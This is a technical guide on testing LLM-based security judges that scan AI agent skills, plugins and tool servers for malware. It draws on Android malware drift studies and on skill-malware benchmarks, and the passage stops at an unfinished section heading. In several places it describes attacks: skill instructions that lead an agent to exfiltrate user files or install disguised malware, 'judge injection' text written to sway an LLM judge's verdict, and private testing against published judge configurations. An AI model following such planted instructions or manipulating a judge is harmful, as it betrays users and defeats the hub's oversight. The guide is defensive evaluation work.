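# How to test LLM security judges for agent components against time and adaptive attackers

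## What a security judge for agent components does, and how its accuracy can fall

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks for a user on its own by reading files, running commands and calling online services. Users extend agents with components that other people write: skills, plugins and tool servers. A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts. The agent follows the instructions and runs the scripts with its user's privileges. People publish and install skills through public sites called skill hubs, such as ClawHub and skills.sh.

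Some of these components are malware. The security firm Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, a count that later rose to 824 (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026, *ClawHub Security Signals*). Hubs are too large for people to check by hand. skills.sh alone has more than 60,000 skills, according to Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh*. So hubs increasingly use a security judge, a language model (with its prompt and surrounding code) that reads a component and decides whether it is malicious.

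A judge's test score is useful only if it predicts how well the judge will do on future components, including some from people who know how it works. Test scores for earlier malware classifiers often failed to predict this. How far the same problem applies to judges depends on what a judge reads, how it reaches a verdict and where its knowledge comes from.

### Code and instruction in one folder

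Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* introduced the Agent Skills format, and the company made it an open standard on 18 December 2025. The format's *Specification* requires only one file, SKILL.md, which contains a name and a description followed by free-form instructions for the agent. Optional subfolders hold scripts, reference documents and assets such as templates. An agent loads skills in stages. At startup, it reads the name and description of every installed skill, which take about 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill. It loads the full SKILL.md when a task seems to match the description, and opens the other files only when it needs them.

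The specification's sample skill, pdf-processing, extracts text from PDFs, fills in forms and merges files. It is harmless and does nothing outside its description. If a user asks for the text of a contract, the agent matches the request to that description, loads the skill's instructions, runs an extraction script from its folder and returns the text.

A skill that summarizes CSV spreadsheet files can be malicious in its code or in its written instructions. The documentation of OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026), a scanning tool from the foundation behind ClawHub, uses a deliberately malicious example built by the security firm Trail of Bits. Its script also prints every environment variable on the machine, and these often include developers' passwords and access keys. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a CSV summarizer that needs no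 malicious code. The last step of its written instructions tells the agent to upload the user's file to an outside address, supposedly for validation. An agent that follows this step leaks the data, and a scanner that checks only scripts would miss the attack.

A skill is both code and instruction because the agent acts on its prose as well as its scripts. OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10*, a list of risks from a security nonprofit, makes the same point and adds that both run with the agent's full permissions. The prose is usually the larger part. Only about 10% of the 67,453 ClawHub skills that Koc and colleagues collected in May 2026 included any code files.

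Studies differ on how often real attacks use each layer. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, confirmed 76 malicious skills for the security company Snyk. All 76 contained malicious code patterns, and 91% also used prompt injection, meaning text written to redirect a model. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, gathered 703 malicious skills from public sources and found almost no prompt injection. In 86.3% of them, the malware was disguised as a trustworthy helper program that the skill supposedly needed.

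The two groups may well be describing similar attacks. A fake prerequisite fits either category, because it is prose that an agent obeys and obeying it puts malware on the disk. Guo and colleagues use one as their example of prompt injection. Anyone who reports a detection rate for prompt injection should state how they categorized these cases.

The other components have the same dual nature. A tool server offers functions that an agent can call, commonly through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, and describes each one in ordinary language. Koc and colleagues note that agents may treat those descriptions as instructions. Plugins are packaged extensions, and OpenClaw's *Security Audits* covers them alongside skills.

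### How current detectors work

A detector is any automatic system that flags malicious items, whether or not it uses a language model (LLM). Yang and colleagues studied six detectors, five of which show the range of designs.

| Detector | Publisher | What examines the skill | Hubs that run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub-Mod | OpenClaw | Fixed rules | ClawHub |
| skill-scanner | Cisco | Fixed rules, optionally with an LLM | SkillMD |
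| skillspector | NVIDIA | Fixed rules, optionally with an LLM | ClawHub, SkillMD |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Tencent | An LLM agent | ClawHub |
| skill-vetter | spclaudehome, a ClawHub user | An LLM agent | None |

The skills.sh hub relies on three outside scanners, from Gen, Socket and Snyk, whose analysis runs remotely, where researchers can't see it. When these scanners flag a skill as malicious, Vercel hides it from search results and the leaderboard. SkillsMP, which indexes over four million skill files, runs no scanner.

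ClawHub-Mod is Yang and colleagues' name for ClawHub's own unnamed rule engine. It compares each readable file with patterns for behaviour such as credential theft, gives each match a severity, and turns the matches into a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. This takes about a twentieth of a second. But the engine can only detect behaviour that someone has written a rule for, and a plain-English request to install a program may contain no command for a rule to match.

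The two hybrids add a language model to rules. Cisco's *Skill Scanner* matches patterns and traces data through code. In its LLM mode, it puts the skill's contents into a single prompt, omitting whatever exceeds its size limits. It then asks the model for findings, each with a severity and an explanation. Yang and colleagues count a skill as blocked if any finding is rated high or critical.

skillspector makes several model calls. Three LLM analyzers inspect each file for different problems, such as a mismatch between what the skill declares and what its code does, and a further LLM pass reviews the findings. (The two hybrids differ in whether the model can overrule the rules, which matters for an attacker who tries to talk the model round.) The documentation for NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* assigns from 5 points for a low-severity finding to 50 for a critical one, raises the total when the skill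 has executable scripts, and recommends against installation from 51 points up. The Trail of Bits skill got 31 points in an example that OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026) published with its first release. skillspector had found the line that reads the environment variables and rated it high. The total still earned only "caution", so a detector can see the attack and let it through.

AI-Infra-Guard uses an LLM agent to inspect each skill. The agent first explores the files with reading and search tools, then compares the behaviour described in SKILL.md with the implementation, then reviews its candidate findings and drops those it considers false alarms. This uses between 170,000 and 306,000 tokens per skill, compared with roughly 8,000 to 11,000 for skill-scanner's single prompt. The tool outputs a safety score out of 100 but no verdict, so Yang and colleagues had to set their own cut-off and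 counted a score of 60 or below as a block.

skill-vetter is itself a skill. It consists of a page of instructions by spclaudehome, in *Skill Vetter*, with fourteen red flags, some questions about permissions and a report form that ends in a verdict. Yang and colleagues ran it inside Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with web access and code execution switched off.

On ClawHub, ClawScan passes these detectors' findings to a final judge, which also inspects the skill itself. GPT-5.5 wrote 99.6% of the verdicts in the snapshot by Koc and colleagues. According to OpenClaw, this review checks whether a component's name, stated purpose, requested authority and contents fit together, and AI-Infra-Guard only supplies evidence to it. Another copy of the same page, OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, also gives the rule-based signals a supporting role. The error rate of skillspector or AI-Infra-Guard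 alone is therefore not ClawHub's error rate.

### What a prompted model has learned

Developers train a conventional malware classifier on files that people have labelled malicious or benign. They turn each file into measurements, such as which system functions it calls, and training adjusts the classifier's weights until its scores separate the two groups. The classifier learns only from those files, so if the newest dates from June, it has learned nothing from July. Developers update it by retraining it on newer files.

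A judge like skill-vetter has no such collection behind it. The language model it calls, known as its backend model, was trained on a large amount of general text, with little or none from after a date called the knowledge cutoff. The judge's prompt gives a working definition of "malicious" but still leaves much for the model to decide. For example, one of skill-vetter's fourteen grounds for immediate rejection is sending data to external servers, yet the same page lists weather skills as low risk, and a weather skill has to send a location to an external server. The backend model must decide which guidance to follow, and different models decide differently.

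General training can still be an advantage. Guo and colleagues found a calculator skill whose script opened a remote command line for an attacker, using code nearly identical to that of an older malicious Python package. A model trained on text about such packages may recognize the trick without having seen a malicious skill. A classifier built on measurements of compiled programs could not take a SKILL.md file as input.

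People can also add knowledge to a judge by editing its prompt. Yang and colleagues examined skill-vetter's mistakes and wrote two extra blocks of instructions to prevent them. The improved prompt therefore contains lessons from labelled examples, although the model's weights did not change. skillspector looks up software dependencies in a live database of known vulnerabilities. Different parts of a judge's knowledge can therefore date from different times. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues date the first documented malware campaign using skills to February 2026. The training data of a backend model with a January cutoff cannot include that campaign, but a prompt edited in March could describe it in detail.

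### Counting a judge's errors

Suppose a judge reads 1,000 skills, of which 40 are malicious. The counts are invented.

| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Benign | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| Total | 84 | 916 | 1,000 |

Suppose a judge examines 1,000 items, 40 malicious and 960 benign, and flags 36 of the malicious items and 48 of the benign ones. Prevalence is the share of all items that are malicious, which is 4%. Recall is the share of malicious items that the judge flags, which is 36 of 40, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of benign items that it flags, which is 48 of 960, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious, which is 36 of 84, or 43%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.58.

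The share of correct verdicts is a poor guide. This judge gets 94.8% right, but passing every skill unread would get 96% right.

Precision and F1 also depend on prevalence. If the same judge reviewed 500 malicious and 500 benign skills with the same recall and false positive rate, its precision would rise to 95% and its F1 to 0.92, even though the judge had not improved. Test sets often have about this balance, which is unusual in hubs.

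### Four causes of falling accuracy

Suppose the judge's recall was 90% on skills published in March and is 70% on those published in September. The drop could have any of four causes. To tell them apart, the hub needs to have kept its old components, the verdicts on them, and ideally a working copy of the old judge.

**Drift** is change over time in the items a detector sees that makes what it learned less accurate. If an unchanged judge still catches 90% of the malicious skills from March when it reads them again, its lower accuracy on newer skills comes from changes in the skills. With drift, the judge should miss more of the newer malicious skills, across many unrelated authors. Benign skills drift too. If honest authors start writing more skills that handle passwords, the false positive rate can rise while recall stays the same.

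The decline may not be smooth. Guo and colleagues found that 81% of the malicious skills they collected came from two accounts. Recall can rise or fall by many points when a campaign (a group of malicious components from one actor, usually near-copies) starts or stops, so campaigns are worth counting as well as skills. If precision has fallen but recall and the false positive rate are steady, malicious skills have probably become rarer.

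**Adaptation by attackers** also makes the judge less accurate on new items than on old ones. An adaptive attacker changes a component in response to what they know or observe about the detector, so the judge should miss more malicious items while its false positive rate barely changes. The clearest sign is an author who has a skill flagged and then submits a similar one that passes. Often this sign will be absent, because OpenClaw has published the scanner and judge configuration that ClawHub runs in production, and an attacker can test privately and submit only the version that works. The hub's logs then show one clean-looking upload and none of the failed attempts, so the logs alone may not be enough to distinguish adaptation from drift.

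A component can become harmful without any change to its package. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 2.9% of ClawHub skills, and 21% of the confirmed malicious ones, relied on unverifiable outside content, such as scripts or instructions fetched at run time. Whoever controls that content can replace it after the review. The files and the verdict in the hub's records stay the same, and a report of harm arrives later.

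**Changes to the judge itself** show up as different verdicts when the judge is run again on the March skills. The verdicts should shift on the day of an update, for old and new components alike. Such updates are frequent. ClawScan's production profile included the antivirus service VirusTotal in OpenClaw's 24 June 2026 release but not in its 17 July release. Swapping the backend model can also change accuracy substantially. Yang and colleagues found that skill-vetter's false positive rate was 7% with DeepSeek-V4 and 31% with GPT-5.4 on the same instructions. They then added two blocks of prompt text, which cut GPT-5.4's false positives on one held-out set from about 66 to 9 out of 150.

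A few changed verdicts are weak evidence that an update affected a judge, because some judges give different verdicts when rerun on the same skills. Over three runs with the same settings, skillspector changed its verdict on 57% of the skills in one dataset, while its F1 varied by only about 0.03. Before a hub blames an update, it needs to know how often the judge's verdicts change without one.

**Judge injection** is text inside a component that is meant to change the judge's verdict. Unlike a rule-based detector, an LLM judge can be swayed by what it reads, and because skills consist of instructions, it must routinely read instructions without following them. Yang and colleagues found a case where AI-Infra-Guard dismissed a prompt-injection finding because it treated SKILL.md as trusted instructions, even though an attacker could have written the file. NVIDIA documents protections against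 such manipulation in skillspector's prompt but gives no figure for how well they work.

The most direct evidence of judge injection comes from judging the same malicious component several times with the suspect text and several times without it. If the version with the text passes much more often than variation between runs can explain, the text is responsible. The signs in a hub's logs are weaker, such as a judge's explanation that repeats the component's own claims to be safe, or a rule finding that the model dismisses. Judge injection can work on the day a judge goes live, and recall then falls as more attackers start using it.

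## How malware classifiers scored well in tests and then failed on later samples

Researchers have measured drift in detail for Android malware because the public archive AndroZoo holds millions of dated apps. Published classifiers had reached F1 scores of up to 0.99, but *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) retested two well-known ones and found that much of their performance came from how researchers had set up the tests.

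DREBIN lists what it finds in an app's files, such as the system functions the app calls and the web addresses it contains. It learned a weight for each possible item in training, and it adds up the weights of the items it finds to reach a verdict. MaMaDroid looks at which functions call which others, turns those patterns into probabilities, and passes them to a large set of decision trees that vote on the verdict.

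### The same apps, split two ways

Pendlebury and colleagues used 129,728 Android apps from January 2014 to December 2016. They counted an app as malicious if at least four of the antivirus engines on VirusTotal flagged it and as benign if none did. They left out the doubtful apps flagged by one to three engines, which make up about 13% of AndroZoo, so their test was probably easier than real use. About 10% of the apps they used were malware, which is within the 6% to 18.8% range of estimates for Android as a whole.

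They first tested the classifiers by ten-fold cross-validation, the usual method at the time, which shuffles all the apps, splits them into ten parts, and tests on each part after training on the other nine. They then used a time-aware split, training on apps from 2014 and testing on apps from 2015 and 2016. They also tried two arrangements that deliberately broke the time order. The table gives the F1 scores when the training and testing data contain the same share of malware.

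| How the data was split | DREBIN, 10% malware | MaMaDroid, 10% malware | DREBIN, 90% malware | MaMaDroid, 90% malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Train on later apps, test on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Benign and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Time-aware split | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

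With 10% malware, DREBIN fell from 0.91 to 0.58 and MaMaDroid from 0.83 to 0.32. The time-aware classifiers were also trained on less data (one year of apps instead of most of three), which may explain some of the drop.

Most of the errors were missed malware. Over the two test years, DREBIN missed 3,851 malicious apps and wrongly flagged 965 benign ones. MaMaDroid missed 5,689 and wrongly flagged 274. MaMaDroid was usually right when it flagged an app, but its recall averaged 0.20, meaning it missed about four in five malicious apps.

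### What a test set full of malware hides

MaMaDroid's published score of 0.99 came from a test in which 86% of the apps were malware. To reproduce the effect of such a high share, Pendlebury and colleagues removed benign apps at random until malware made up 90% of the test set. This raises precision and F1 without improving the classifier. The same happens when a judge is tested on equal numbers of malicious and benign skills. When the training set was also 90% malware, ten-fold cross-validation gave scores of 0.98 and 0.97.

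With 90% malware in the test set, the time-aware F1 scores were 0.94 and 0.96. These scores are nearly worthless because a detector that flags every app would score 0.95, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.90. DREBIN's 0.94 is no better than that. A team that split its data by date but used 90% malware would have wrongly concluded that drift hardly mattered. With 10% malware, flagging every app gives an F1 of 0.18, and the classifiers' real differences become visible.

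### How a random split leaks the answers

Malware comes in families, groups of samples that share much of their code. In a made-up example, a new family appears in March 2016 and has 200 variants by the end of the year. Ten-fold cross-validation splits the variants at random, so each round trains on about 180 of them and tests on about 20. The classifier learns the family's features from the 180 and then recognizes the 20.

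A classifier in real use would not have had this help. If its developers trained it at the end of 2014, it would have to classify all 200 variants without having trained on any of them. The random split measures how well the classifier recognizes families from its training data, but a user needs it to recognize new ones.

Even a family with only three members can leak, because a member in the test set has at least one relative in the training set about 99% of the time. Large families affect the overall score more, though, and a few can dominate a collection. In *AndroTruth*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 8,172 malware samples from experts' reports, and the ten largest of the 187 families supplied 52% of them. Malicious skills may be even more concentrated, since two accounts published most of those that Guo and colleagues collected. Tuning a judge's prompt on a random half of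 such a collection and testing it on the other half creates the same leak.

DREBIN scored 0.76 when trained on later apps and tested on earlier ones, and 0.58 when the order was reversed. Old malware families often persist in later data, so the later training data may already include variants of the malware in the test set.

Dates can also leak when the benign and malicious samples come from different years. Suppose all the malware in a dataset dates from 2014 and all the benign apps from 2016, and Android gained a new system function in 2015. Only the benign apps can call that function. In training, the classifier learns that an app which calls it is safe, and this rule also works on a test set from the same two sources. In use, the classifier will treat a call to the function as a sign of safety even when the app is malicious. MaMaDroid's original data had a mismatch of this kind, with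 malware from 2010 to 2016 but benign apps only from 2013 and March 2016.

When Pendlebury and colleagues deliberately mismatched the periods, MaMaDroid scored 0.65, twice its time-aware score. A mismatch can also lower a score. In a later experiment with five years of apps, DREBIN scored 0.30 with mismatched periods and 0.47 with matching ones. A mismatch therefore makes a score unreliable, and readers can't tell from the score alone whether it is too high or too low.

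A classifier can use where samples were published, as well as their age, to separate malware from benign apps. In *Breaking Out from the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) trained DREBIN on benign apps from Google Play and malware from other app stores. DREBIN largely learned to tell the stores apart, so it scored 0.90 on a test set with the same arrangement but 0.08 when the malware came from Google Play and the benign apps from other stores.

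### Three constraints and a score over time

Pendlebury and colleagues set three constraints for a realistic test:

1. **Training before testing.** Every training item must be older than every test item. In symbols, time(s) < time(t) for every s in the training set and every t in the test set.
2. **Matching time windows.** Within each test period, such as a month, the benign and malicious items must come from the same dates. The training set should follow this rule too, or the classifier may learn to tell items apart by their age.
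3. **A realistic malware ratio.** The share of malware in the test set, δ, should be as close as possible to the estimated share in the wild, σ̂, so that δ ≈ σ̂. For Android they used 10%. Developers remain free to choose the share in the training set.

The constraints are still in use. The test plan in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) follows the two constraints about time, but half of its test set is malware. To compensate, it repeats the main measurements after removing some of the malware from each week, at ratios including one malicious file per 55 benign ones. It also includes one random split of the same files to measure how much a random split inflates the score.

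A single F1 for a long test period blurs good early months with bad later ones. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore proposed the area under time, or AUT. To compute it, an evaluator measures performance separately in each of N periods, plots the results and takes the area under the line that joins them, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If f(k) is the score in period k, then

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2, summed over k = 1 to N − 1.

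A hypothetical detector has F1 scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.40 over five months. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.85, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.45, which add up to 2.65. Dividing by 4 gives an AUT of about 0.66.

A detector that improved every month, with the same five scores in reverse order, would also have an AUT of 0.66. AUT is useful for comparing detectors over the same period, but it does not show whether a detector is getting worse, so evaluators should publish the monthly scores beside it.

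Over the 24 test months, the AUT for F1 was 0.58 for DREBIN, 0.32 for MaMaDroid, and 0.64 for a neural network that used DREBIN's features. MaMaDroid had looked like the best of the three based on the scores in the original papers. Training MaMaDroid on 50% malware instead of 10% raised its AUT to 0.53 but also raised its false alarms from 274 to 4,160.

### Four more years of apps, and two other kinds of file

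Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in an extended version of *TESSERACT*. They used 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, training the classifiers on apps from 2014 and testing them on apps from the next four years. DREBIN's F1 fell from 0.85 under ten-fold cross-validation to 0.47 on the later apps. The neural network, now called DeepDrebin, fell from 0.84 to 0.36. It had outperformed DREBIN in the first study, but over these 48 months its AUT was 0.49 and DREBIN's was 0.50.

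DREBIN's AUT declined unevenly, from 0.75 in the first three months to 0.62 in the last three months of the first year. It fell to 0.31 early in the third year, recovered to 0.55 late in the fourth, and was 0.14 in the final three months. DREBIN scored 0.75 after training on only one year of apps, so most of the fall below that level probably has a cause other than the smaller training set.

Results like these depend on the dataset, as Chow and colleagues found when they compared two Android datasets that both obeyed all three constraints. DREBIN, trained on 2014 data and tested on 2015 data, had an AUT of 0.90 on the first and 0.69 on the second. Most of the first dataset's malware came from a different source than its benign apps, which by itself can inflate a score. The choice of training year also affected results on the second dataset, where the AUT of a classifier called MalScan ranged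 from 0.42 to 0.83.

When Chow and colleagues sorted apps by estimated publication date instead of by a date inside each app's file, the performance of all five of their classifiers declined more over time. Pendlebury and colleagues had used the date inside the file, so they may have understated drift.

Kan and colleagues also tested Windows programs and PDF files, and found much less drift in both. For Windows they used the EMBER dataset, with about 404,000 programs from 2017 and 2018. A classifier trained on the first three months had an AUT of 0.80 over the remaining 21. Its F1 dropped after January 2018 and then levelled off. This drop is hard to attribute to drift because EMBER's creators deliberately put harder-to-detect malware into the 2018 data.

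The PDF classifier, Hidost, barely declined. It was trained on four weeks of files from 2012 and had an AUT of 0.97 over the next ten weeks. Kan and colleagues suggest that malicious PDFs are easier to recognize because many attacks rely on embedded JavaScript. They also concede that ten weeks may be too short for drift to appear, which seems more important, since DREBIN also changed little in its first nine months.

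More recent Windows data also shows a mild decline. *AsmRAG* (2026) reports that the F1 of a classifier built on EMBER's features fell from 0.948 on files from mid-2023 to 0.905 on files from the second half of 2024. AsmRAG itself, which uses a language model and looks up known code with similar behavior, fell from 0.968 to 0.951. This weakly suggests that detectors that compare code behavior may age more slowly, though the result comes from the system's own developers.

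Windows changes more slowly than Android, and Kan and colleagues think Windows malware does too. Agent components are more like Android, because both their format and the agents that load them are new and changing. This is a reason to expect drift in agent components, but it is not evidence of how much drift there will be.

### Twelve years of Android

The longest of these records is *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 858,859 apps from 2013 to 2025. It excludes 2015 because AndroZoo had too few apps from that year. Kamol, Lopez and colleagues trained six kinds of model on apps from 2013 and tested them on three later groups. The results were typical for LightGBM, which combines many decision trees and used features much like DREBIN's.

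| Apps in the test set | F1 | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 2016 and 2017 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| 2018 to 2025 | 0.36 | 0.84 |

ROC-AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen malicious app a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Unlike F1, ROC-AUC does not depend on the share of apps that are malicious or on the threshold for flagging an app.

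The two measures give different estimates of the damage, partly because the prevalence of malware changes. In this dataset, the share of malware rises to 62% in 2020 and falls to about 1.3% in 2025. A detector with a constant recall of 80% and a constant false positive rate of 5% would have an F1 of 0.87 on the 2020 apps and 0.29 on the 2025 apps. Some of the low scores after 2018 are therefore weak evidence of drift.

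The earlier collapse, from 0.92 to 0.40, is much better evidence because changes in the share of malware cannot explain it. Malware made up 40% of the training data, 44% of the 2016 apps and 29% of the 2017 apps. ROC-AUC also fell. The 0.40 is an average with a spread of 32 points across runs and years, which suggests that results differed greatly between the two years.

Adding features from running the apps and from the structure of their code helped. Kamol and colleagues' best LightGBM combination of features scored 0.48 on the apps from 2018 to 2025, which was still about half its score on apps from 2014.

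They also compared each year's apps with those from 2013 and found that benign apps had changed more than malicious ones, which can raise a fixed classifier's false positive rate. But Chow and colleagues cite earlier work on one of their datasets that found new malware families were the main cause of lost accuracy. The two findings are compatible because a feature can change a lot without affecting many verdicts.

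No one can yet compile a record like this for agent components. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) notes that data collected at a single moment cannot show drift, however an evaluator splits it. Documented malware campaigns using skills go back less than a year, so even a complete archive would be short.

### Why drift is not proof of evasion

Android classifiers lost much of their accuracy on later apps in several datasets and with several kinds of model. None of these experiments included an attacker, so the losses are not evidence that attackers learned to beat the classifiers. Pendlebury and colleagues trained their copy of DREBIN after every app in their test set had been written, so nobody writing malware in 2015 could have tested an app against that copy and changed whatever it caught.

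Ordinary change is enough to cause much of the decline. New malware families replace old ones, Android adds and removes functions, and honest developers adopt new tools. Some malware authors surely altered their apps to get past antivirus products, and those changes may have hidden the apps from DREBIN too. But an archive of finished apps does not record why an author changed something, so a falling score doesn't show how much was due to deliberate evasion.

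Pendlebury and colleagues describe deliberate evasion as a worst case of drift. DREBIN's 0.58 is thus its score against people who were not targeting it. A time-aware test of a security judge would likewise measure performance without targeted attacks, so it could overestimate how well the judge will do against someone who has read its published prompt. Deliberate evasion needs a separate test that includes an attacker. How drift and evasion interact is largely unknown even for Android, according to *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), a study of more than a decade of apps.

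## Building a test set that does not flatter the judge

Every test of a judge, with or without an attacker, starts from a collection of labelled skills. The judge's score can change by many points depending on how the people who build the collection define and check the labels, choose the samples and benign skills, and handle copies.

### What counts as malicious

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, searched 98,380 skills from two registries and confirmed 157 as malicious. To count as malicious, a skill had to do at least one of six things, such as stealing credentials or running code fetched from elsewhere, and its implementation had to point to deliberate abuse rather than a bug. Two of the researchers independently reviewed the 762 skills that had behaved suspiciously in a sandbox (an isolated test machine). They agreed on 94.5% of verdicts, with a Cohen's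 kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, of 0.89. The registries later removed all 157 skills.

In November 2026, Yang and colleagues reviewed the same 157 skills and confirmed only 95. They asked separately what a skill's author intended and whether the skill could do harm:

- **Malicious:** the author meant to compromise the user, whether or not the skill would succeed.
- **Suspicious:** the intent is unclear, for example because the skill contains unexplained obfuscated text.
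- **Risky:** the intent is legitimate, but the skill could do damage.
- **Benign:** the intent is legitimate, and the reviewers found no harmful behaviour.

Of the other 62 skills, 34 turned out to be benign and 28 were risky or suspicious. The same review confirmed 148 of 193 distinct wild skills from the MalSkillBench collection.

Two careful teams disagreed about 39% of a dataset whose kappa was 0.89. A high kappa means that two people applied one definition in the same way, not that another team would accept the definition. The removals are also weak support, because a registry has good reason to take down a skill that is merely risky.

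The definition can change a score more than the choice of judge. Suppose a judge flags 90 of the 95 confirmed skills and 10 of the 62 disputed ones (invented counts). Its recall is 64% under the original labels and 95% under the revised ones.

Even repeated review leaves borderline cases. *SkillSieve* (2026) describes a set of 390 skills that people reviewed in several rounds in April 2026. An audit in July still relabeled one developer tool from malicious to benign, because it was high-risk but not malicious. With only 55 malicious skills in the set, each such change moves recall by up to two percentage points.

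Yang and colleagues left the risky and suspicious skills out of their tests because the detectors have no separate category for them. This probably makes the test easier than real use, as it did when Pendlebury and colleagues left out doubtful Android apps. A hub still has to decide what to do with these skills. An evaluator could keep them as a third group and report how often the judge flags them, without counting those verdicts as right or wrong.

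### Wild samples and generated ones

Guo and colleagues released MalSkillBench in June 2026 with 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills. They found 703 of the malicious skills in the wild and took 27 from the test suites of existing scanners. A language model wrote the other 3,214.

The 703 samples found in the wild were so alike that the team generated more. 81% of the wild samples came from two accounts, and 609 delivered malware. To cover other attacks, the team defined 108 combinations of where an attack sits (code, instructions or both), what it does and how it fits into the skill. The model then wrote skills for every combination, hiding the attacks in legitimate skills.

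Each generated skill had to carry out its intended attack in a test before it entered the collection. A coding agent in a sandbox received a request that matched the skill's advertised purpose, while monitoring software recorded its files, network connections and processes. The team kept a skill if the evidence matched a sign of the intended attack, or if a second language model judged with at least 70% confidence that the attack had occurred. The generator could revise a failed skill up to three times. Of the 3,757 candidates, 3,214 eventually passed.

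The recall of the antivirus service VirusTotal depends heavily on the mix of samples. It is 21.6% on all of MalSkillBench and 87.9% on the wild skills alone. The counts below follow from the published rates.

| Malicious skills | Number | Flagged by VirusTotal | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild, delivering malware | 609 | 605 | 99.3% |
| Wild, all other attacks | 94 | 13 | 14% |
| Generated or from test suites | 3,241 | 233 | 7% |
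| Total | 3,944 | 851 | 21.6% |

VirusTotal is very good at detecting malware delivery and poor at detecting nearly everything else. Antivirus engines recognize known malicious programs and the commands that download them, and most of the wild skills lead to such a program. Recall on a mixed set is a weighted average, R = Σ wᵢRᵢ, where wᵢ is the share of malicious skills in group i and Rᵢ is the recall on that group. The reversal occurs because wild malware delivery has a weight of 0.87 in the wild set and 0.15 in the full set.

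Guo and colleagues are half right to conclude that scores on wild samples alone are misleading. The 21.6% on the full set is no more natural than the 87.9% on wild samples, because it depends on a decision to generate similar numbers of skills for each combination. If next month's attackers behave like last month's, the wild score is the better forecast. The full set is more useful for finding gaps that attackers could move into, and for that purpose the recall on each type of attack matters more than the overall score.

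One such gap is attacks that consist only of instructions.

| Detector | Recall, attack in code | Recall, attack in instructions only |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry's Skill Scanner, rules and LLM | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 99.2% | 74.8% |
| skill-scanner, rules and LLM | 96.5% | 83.1% |
| skill-scanner, rules only | 46.9% | 18.7% |

Sentry's detector was the strongest and lost only two points on prompt injection, although the paper's abstract describes the strongest detector as collapsing there. It also flagged 937 of the 4,000 benign skills, so part of its recall came from flagging skills too readily. The other detectors did collapse, most severely on skills that slant what the agent tells its user. AI-Infra-Guard caught 35.8% of those, and skill-scanner with an LLM caught 32.1%.

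Some detectors that do well on generated attacks fail badly on real ones. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) ran the same detectors on MalSkillBench, the mostly synthetic SkillTrustBench, and the 157 wild skills. The LLM-based detectors used small language models.

| Detector | Recall, MalSkillBench | Recall, SkillTrustBench | Recall, 157 wild skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillWard | 61% | 82% | 7% |
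| skillspector, rules and LLM | 64% | 92% | 21% |
| skill-scanner, rules and LLM | 91% | 95% | 82% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| skill-vetter | 88% | 92% | 89% |

SkillWard, an open-source scanner from Fangcun AI, caught only 11 of the 157 skills. Disputed labels can't explain this, because even if all 62 skills that Yang and colleagues declined to confirm were among its misses, it caught at most 11 of the 95 real ones. But results for skill-vetter and AI-Infra-Guard barely changed on wild samples, so the drop doesn't affect every detector.

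*Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026) reports a similar gap for an LLM judge. Its overall F1 was 0.949, but it caught only 28 of 44 real-world malicious skills, a recall of 64%. The 95% confidence interval is wide because the sample is small, but even its upper end, about 76%, is well below the recall you would expect from that F1. The lower end is about 49%.

Small test sets can also make a judge look better than it is. In *SkillVetBench* (2026), an LLM judge caught all 78 malicious skills, including 19 prompt injections, none of which VirusTotal flagged. But a judge with a true recall of 96% would get a perfect score on 78 independent samples about one time in 24. *SkillVetBench* acknowledges that 100 labelled skills are not enough to show that a judge is perfect.

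Another weakness of wild samples is that they include only the attacks somebody found. Liu and colleagues ran each candidate skill for at most 60 seconds, so they could miss slow attacks. They later checked 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed, and 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions to unfold. At that rate, they missed roughly 80 attacks, half as many as they found. Another 93.2% of the checked skills contained triggers that never fired in the sandbox, and it is unclear whether those skills are attacks.

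Generated samples are limited by their makers' ingenuity. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) built 266 malicious skills for *SkillsMetric*, mostly by inserting attacks into real ones, and acknowledge that this cannot fully reproduce the disguises of a determined attacker. The sandbox check also removes attacks that work only occasionally. In MalSkillBench, 89.7% of the instruction attacks that took over a skill's whole purpose passed the check, compared with 62.5% of those that relied on hidden text.

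A test set needs both wild and generated skills, scored separately. Wild skills are the better basis for a headline figure, although there are still few independent ones. Generated skills work best for checking which attacks the judge recognizes.

### When a language model supplies the labels

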